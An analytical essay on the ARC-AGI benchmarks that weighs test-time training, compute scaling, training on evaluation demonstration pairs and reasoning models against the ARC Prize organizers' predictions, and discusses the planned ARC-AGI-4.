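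Two of the rows come from Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, who ran the most careful comparison so far. They combined five amounts of earlier training with four amounts of training on each new puzzle, for both networks. They measured an amount of training by the number of examples the network practises on:

```
examples = demonstration pairs × altered versions × times each version appears
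```

A puzzle with three pairs, in 51 versions that each appear 100 times, gives 15,300 examples. The larger setting used about 300,000, roughly 20 times as many.

Their VARC scores differ from the originals for two reasons. They left out the roughly 400,000 extra Re-ARC examples that Hu and colleagues had used, which probably explains most of the drop from 54.5% to 40.0%. Their best result without earlier training used 20 times as much practice per puzzle, which probably explains the rise from 26.4% to 35.5%.

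Adaptation alone solves between a fifth and a third of these tasks, more than most static models do. Training on other puzzles adds 5 to 28 percentage points. ARC Prize guessed in 2025 that HRM would score about 21% if it trained on each puzzle separately, and the results for TRM and Vakde's network suggest the guess was good. VARC does better, presumably because its design includes useful assumptions about pictures.

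The organizers' contrast between static and adaptive systems leaves out how much a system already knows about ARC-like rules. That knowledge matters about as much as the ability to adapt, because adaptation has to build on it.

### Adaptation or more compute?

Critics have also attributed the gains to computing power. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, an essay on the 2024 results, calls them "the bitter lesson of ARC". The phrase refers to an article in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that methods that use large amounts of data and computation beat methods with built-in knowledge. The essay points out that ARC was supposed to reward systems that use few resources on a new task, whereas the winners made many altered copies of each puzzle and generated many candidate answers.

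This is a good objection to calling the winners efficient, but a weaker one to the claim about adaptation. Test-time training is one way of using compute, so the claim depends on whether it works better than other uses. In Cole and Osman's test, using extra compute for voting with fixed weights gained 8 points, while using it for training gained 26.

More of the same adaptation brings only gradual gains. In every comparison that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck made, 20 times as much practice per puzzle raised the score, but the median gain was 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM, less than 1.5 points per doubling. Each score comes from a single run, so the consistency of the gains is more convincing than any one of them. With the extra practice, VARC took almost half an hour per task on an A100, a data-centre processor. At that speed, a contest run would need more than twice the processor time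 that the rules allow.

ARC Prize's statement that more compute could not have got o3's results out of GPT-4 is harder to defend, because Greenblatt's program search reached 43% with GPT-4o, a model of that generation. That score supports the organizers' view that searching for a solution to each task is what matters. It also contradicts their conclusion from o3 that "architecture is everything", since Greenblatt added the search without changing the model.

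ARC-specific training may have contributed to o3's score too, and ARC Prize acknowledged at the time that it had not tested a version without that training. But the released o3, which had no ARC-specific training, still scored far above GPT-4o, so most of the improvement probably didn't depend on it.

### Is it fair to train on the evaluation tasks?

HRM, TRM and Vakde's network all train on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, mixed with those of the training tasks. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the procedure. The program splits each task into separate pairs, and the network learns to produce each output from its input but never trains on the answers to the test inputs. Researchers call this protocol transductive, though "transduction" can also mean predicting a grid directly.

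When these results appeared, some people accused the developers of training on the test. Vakde replies that the phrase means training on the hidden answers, which nobody did, and that ARC gives every solver the demonstration pairs to learn from. Vakde is right, and the ARChitects' winning program learned from the same kind of information. Some critics also cited the organizers' rule that a test taker must not know what the test will be. Vakde reads that rule as applying to a system's designers, and the organizers' acceptance of test-time training supports this reading.

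A better objection is that these networks learn all the evaluation tasks together, while a person meets them one at a time. Vakde accepts this point. HRM identifies each puzzle by a number, and ARC Prize found that it can't attempt a puzzle whose number it has not trained on. A new puzzle therefore requires more training, which makes the network much less useful outside a benchmark that provides all its questions at once. The Kaggle contest provides them all at once, so its rules allow the method.

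Vakde objects that TRM's advertised 7 million parameters leave out more than 100 million learned values stored for individual puzzles, and says these values make the network more like a lookup table.

Giving the network the demonstration pairs as input would avoid both problems, but this is hard to make work with so little data. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes versions of HRM and TRM that do this. The HRM versions solved none of 80 development tasks, and the best TRM run solved one of the 400 evaluation tasks. These were exploratory runs with fairly short training, so they don't rule out the approach. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that the approach had worked for them on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles.

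Learning all the tasks together may give TRM an advantage of about seven points. Its published score is 44.6%, and the best that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck got from it one task at a time was 37.5%. But Hu and colleagues found that VARC scored about ten points lower when trained on all the test tasks together than when trained on each separately, perhaps because the network forgot what it had learned earlier. The ARChitects also did slightly better with separate training. The objection therefore justifies discounting HRM's and TRM's scores somewhat, but it doesn't weaken the case for test-time training, since the strongest systems handle each task separately.

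### Does reasoning with fixed weights count as adaptation?

While a reasoning model works on a puzzle, its weights stay the same and only the text it has written changes. Chollet and colleagues count this as refinement because they regard a chain of thought as a program in ordinary language that turns one internal state of the model into another. But that description also fits a model that writes out an answer grid one cell at a time, which is static inference. The feedback signal in their definition must therefore be what distinguishes refinement from static inference.

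A chain of thought can contain such a signal. In the falling-cells task from the first section, a model might write that everything moves to the bottom row, check this against the second pair, notice that the 2 stops on top of the 4, and change the rule. The demonstration outputs play the same role here as in test-time training. Chollet and colleagues quote excerpts from Claude Opus 4.5 that contain such corrections.

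Feedback in text is less reliable than feedback from running code, as ARC Prize pointed out about o3 in 2024. Running a Python program shows whether it reproduces the known outputs, but a model has to judge its own written reasoning and can misjudge it, especially on unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize also assumed that a second model guided o3's search, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Nguyen and Trinh had Qwen3.8-27B reason alone to produce its first answer to each puzzle, which suggests that a second model isn't necessary.

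Whether the organizers' claim still holds in 2026 depends on how test-time adaptation is defined. Nguyen and Trinh's best entry scored 56.67% on ARC-AGI-2 without changing its weights during the run. If only weight changes count as adaptation, the entry is static and the claim is false. If long reasoning also counts, the claim holds, but the definition excludes so few successful methods that it is hard to see what could refute the claim. Even Wind's 2020 program counts under the loosest definition, because it searched for a new rule for each puzzle.

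The history also makes the change look less sudden. Akyürek and colleagues trace the idea of adjusting a model to each new case to 1992 work on "local learning", and MindsAI was already using it on ARC in 2023. In 2024, large neural networks began working on each puzzle before answering it, as search programs had done from the start.

Cole and Osman proposed a more specific theory, that new abstractions can come from a network combined with its training algorithm, and not just from a network that has finished training. The success of reasoning models shows that a model can handle a new puzzle without updating its weights, but not how much of that success comes from checking ideas against the demonstration pairs. An experiment could test this by letting a model reason at the same length while preventing it from going back to the pairs, but none of these studies included one.

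## Which of the organizers' conclusions about progress have held?

The organizers were mostly right about which methods would spread, but they often underestimated what machines would soon be able to do. Commercial models began using long reasoning and search about when the organizers predicted. The organizers expected that solving ARC-AGI-2 cheaply would take new science, but cheap solutions arrived within eleven months, apparently without it. They also expected people to keep learning new games in fewer moves than machines, but a commercial model beat the human baseline for moves in September 2026.

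### Search while answering

In January 2025 Chollet and colleagues predicted that every frontier system would adopt program synthesis (writing programs to solve a problem) and related kinds of search within 12 to 24 months, or by January 2027 at the latest. Search in a loose sense arrived well before then. The leading models of 2026 try out ideas in long chains of reasoning and drop the ones that fail, and the organizers regard such a chain as a program in ordinary language.

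The models write programs in the strict sense when they have tools to run them. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the Duke harness that lets a model run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what it then saw. In the Standard harness, where it couldn't run code, it made up an algebraic shorthand for its notes. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. So the forecast was right in substance, although writing code isn't a fixed part of how these models answer.

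The same 2024 report wrongly claimed that only a combination of induction and transduction could compete for the top score. It based this on the best entries using one method alone, which had scored around 40%. NVARC won the next contest with networks that predict grids directly, and the ARChitects' 53.5% in 2024 had also come from direct prediction.

Chollet and colleagues also expected program search guided by neural networks to outperform brute force, after the two had tied at about 40%. It did on ARC-AGI-2, but it cost far more. Poetiq's harness reached 54% at $31 per task, while AlexNot solved 13% of the public tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. However, the organizers had designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute force.

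### Test-time training outside the contest

Chollet and colleagues expected test-time training to become the main way language models handle tasks unlike anything in their training. They thought it would be harder than program synthesis for companies to build into products, and that "it, or a derivative" would become popular from 2026.

Contest teams had already made test-time training their standard method by 2024, but there was still no public sign of it in commercial products by December 2026. Even the Provider Adapter harness changes only the model's input, not its weights.

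Long reasoning has probably replaced test-time training. Turning it on raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on ARC-AGI-2 by 41 points, a larger gain than test-time training gave any model in the 2024 comparisons, though those used ARC-AGI-1. Long reasoning is also easier to sell, since NVARC's program trained for 3 to 14 minutes on each puzzle, a long wait for a chatbot user. The forecast could still come true because it gave a starting year but no end date, though the evidence from 2026 is against it.

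### One hundred million programs

The organizers' estimate that Ryan Greenblatt's search would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 remains untested. His system scored 43% with thousands of programs per task. If that means about 5,000, then 100 million is 20,000 times as many, or a little over 14 doublings, so the estimate implies a steady gain of about three points per doubling.

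The estimate became irrelevant because it held the model fixed. Suppose each program a model writes has the same small chance q of being right, independently of the others. Then

```
chance that at least one of N programs is right = 1 − (1 − q)^N
```

and the number of programs needed for an even chance is roughly 0.69 / q:

| Chance that one program is right | Programs needed for an even chance |
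|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 1 in 10 | 7 |

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the lesson about where to spend effort is sound. A model that is 100 times as likely to write the right program may need as little as a hundredth of the computing.

Better models lowered the price per task within about a year. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, which covers 82 approaches as of February 2026, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% for $1.88. The organizers' estimate had implied at least $20,000 per task.

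The survey reports that the cost per task fell 390-fold in one year, from $4,500 for o3, and attributes much of the fall to running fewer attempts in parallel. The o3 preview made 1,024 attempts at each task on its high setting, so at the survey's price one attempt cost about $4.40, less than half of what GPT-5.2 Pro costs per task. The saving therefore came from needing fewer attempts, not from cheaper ones. This still seems like real progress, because a model that is right the first time has less need for repeated attempts.

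### Is AI reasoning tied to knowledge?

The organizers' main conclusion from 2025 was that AI could now reliably automate any kind of task if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the field and there is a way to check the answers (ARC Prize, 2025). Competitive programming meets both conditions, since models have read a great deal of code and a program either passes its tests or fails them. The organizers found the first condition strange because, in their view, human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way.

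The survey agrees, citing the hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples that the 2025 winners needed to reach 24%. But that result comes from a 4-billion-parameter model prepared in one way, so it is weak evidence about AI reasoning in general. A year later, Qwen3.8-27B got almost the same live score before Nguyen and Trinh had trained it on any puzzles.

The thesis is hard to test because nobody has an independent measure of how much a model knows about a field. If the model succeeds, one can always conclude that it knew enough. The best evidence comes from cases where the score changes but the knowledge doesn't, as when the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% on the games. GPT-6 Astra already knew enough to play them, and memory had held it back.

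The second condition has held up better. An interactive game gives the player feedback after every move. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Seeing and remembering how the game responded apparently mattered more than long deliberation between moves.

Some outside readers saw the memory problem early. In July, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was under 8%, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether the gap between people and machines was a temporary artefact that better memory would remove. Most of the gap closed within two months. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented the failures of spring 2026 as systematic flaws in reasoning. The errors were real, but GPT-6 Astra's September scores show that they weren't lasting limits of this kind of model.

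Before the launch, the organizers expected that even an AI that could finish a game would need many more moves than a person. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had failed for frontier models. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that understands how a game works plays it about as efficiently as a person.

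### Engineering or new science?

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues expected engineering to close the accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-2 and new science to close the efficiency gap. The accuracy prediction held almost immediately. The survey lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% for $13.62 per task by February, and Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% in June.

The organizers' conclusion about efficiency was probably wrong. Four teams passed 85% cheaply in the next contest, and every step Nguyen and Trinh documented on the way to 57% used techniques that already existed in January. The winners may have had a new idea that explains the rest of the improvement. One could also argue that the science happened inside the companies that built the open models. Chollet and colleagues never said where engineering ends and science begins, so they could still make that argument.

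*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* similarly asked in February whether expensive systems were closing the gap in reasoning or only hiding it with scale. At the time, frontier systems spent $7 to $14 per task to stay near 85%, while contest entries scored 16% to 24%. The December results show that the gap is closing, at least when judged by the cost of running a system.

They also undercut the survey's central finding, that every approach's score falls by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 because of a fundamental weakness in combining rules. The survey's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6, 93.0% and 68.8%, differ by a factor of only 1.35. By December the best scores were 98.5% and 95.8%, so the weakness had mostly disappeared within ten months and was not fundamental.

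Critics have interpreted the same scores less favorably. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) attributes them to optimization. Poetiq, for instance, had to adjust both its prompt and its code to get 75% on the public tasks with a new model. The organizers called this engineering, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much credit it deserves. The criticism is fair when applied to a harness tuned on public puzzles, but weaker when applied to programs that scored above 85% on private ones.

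Vakde objects that efficiency should mean learning from little data. By that measure the benchmark is still unsolved, if we exclude language models, large sets of synthetic puzzles and systems with a lot of human insight built in. Vakde's network, trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, solved 7% of ARC-AGI-2. The organizers' contest measured the cost of a run, but they may still be right that new science is needed if the gap they mean is in learning from little data.

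GPT-6 Astra's best run used fewer moves than people did but cost about ten times as much per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. People finished about 42% of their attempts at the public games, so a completed game cost roughly $35. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 each.

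### Was machine invention still science fiction?

The boldest claim in the January 2026 report was that machines that adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". In July, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks, when the model was scoring under 8% on ARC-AGI-3. That autumn, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI also published a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force.

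According to Faisal, the organizers see the autumn proofs as a sign that frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them. They also see the proofs as evidence of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: choosing goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

This closely fits their two conditions. Models' training data covers mathematics thoroughly, and proofs can be checked. The Riemann proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. In their January report, the organizers had already acknowledged that AI could produce new knowledge in such fields, citing a quantum physics result from a loop in which one component proposed answers and another verified them. They also expected a steady run of such results over the following 12 to 24 months, and so far they have been right. They expected the technology to take another five to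 ten years to spread through business, but it is too early to judge that prediction.

The word "exhaustively" is harder to accept. It suggests a machine trying every possibility, and the space of mathematical proofs is too large for such a search to get far. Generations of mathematicians knew exactly what the Riemann hypothesis says and had the existing methods, but did not find a proof. The proof either contains new ideas or combines known ones in a way nobody had managed, and for a problem that old the difference may be small. Mathematicians can study the proof to determine which it is.

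The organizers can still defend the January sentence on its narrowest reading, because people posed these problems, a person guided part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, and answering an old question differs from opening a new field. There is outside support for the idea that something is missing. Owen (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Still, "science fiction" was a poor description of a limit that machines came this close to within a year.

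### ARC-AGI-4

The organizers are building a fourth benchmark, due in the first quarter of 2027, for what they call the invention gap. Its tasks are meant to require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. It also noted a limitation of ARC-AGI-3, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals.

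A new version follows from Chollet's definition of the finish line. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each version has lasted a shorter time than the one before:

| Version | Launch | Frontier system above 85% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | o3 preview, December 2024 | 5 years |
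| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Claude Fable 5, by June 2026 | at most 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with the adapter, September 2026 | 6 months |

No model had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness by December, and ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

Invention will be much harder to score than puzzles. In every ARC version so far, the organizers knew the right answer or could tell when a player had won. If the new tasks can also be checked automatically, the organizers' thesis implies that AI will soon do well on those for which it has the background knowledge. Otherwise, people will have to judge whether an idea is new and good, which is slow and open to dispute.

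Asking a system to rediscover something already known avoids that problem. Case and Danger, whose paper includes a design sketch for ARC-AGI-4, had a version of AlexNot recover known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a few noisy measurements. This is a fair test of AlexNot because it wasn't trained on textbooks, but a language model might have memorized the equations.

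The other difficulty is that ordinary people may also do badly on the tasks, since few can produce a new idea on request in a 90-minute session, whereas nearly everyone can see that cells fall until something stops them. If they do, ARC-AGI-4 may measure something important without meeting Chollet's requirement that the tasks be easy for ordinary people.
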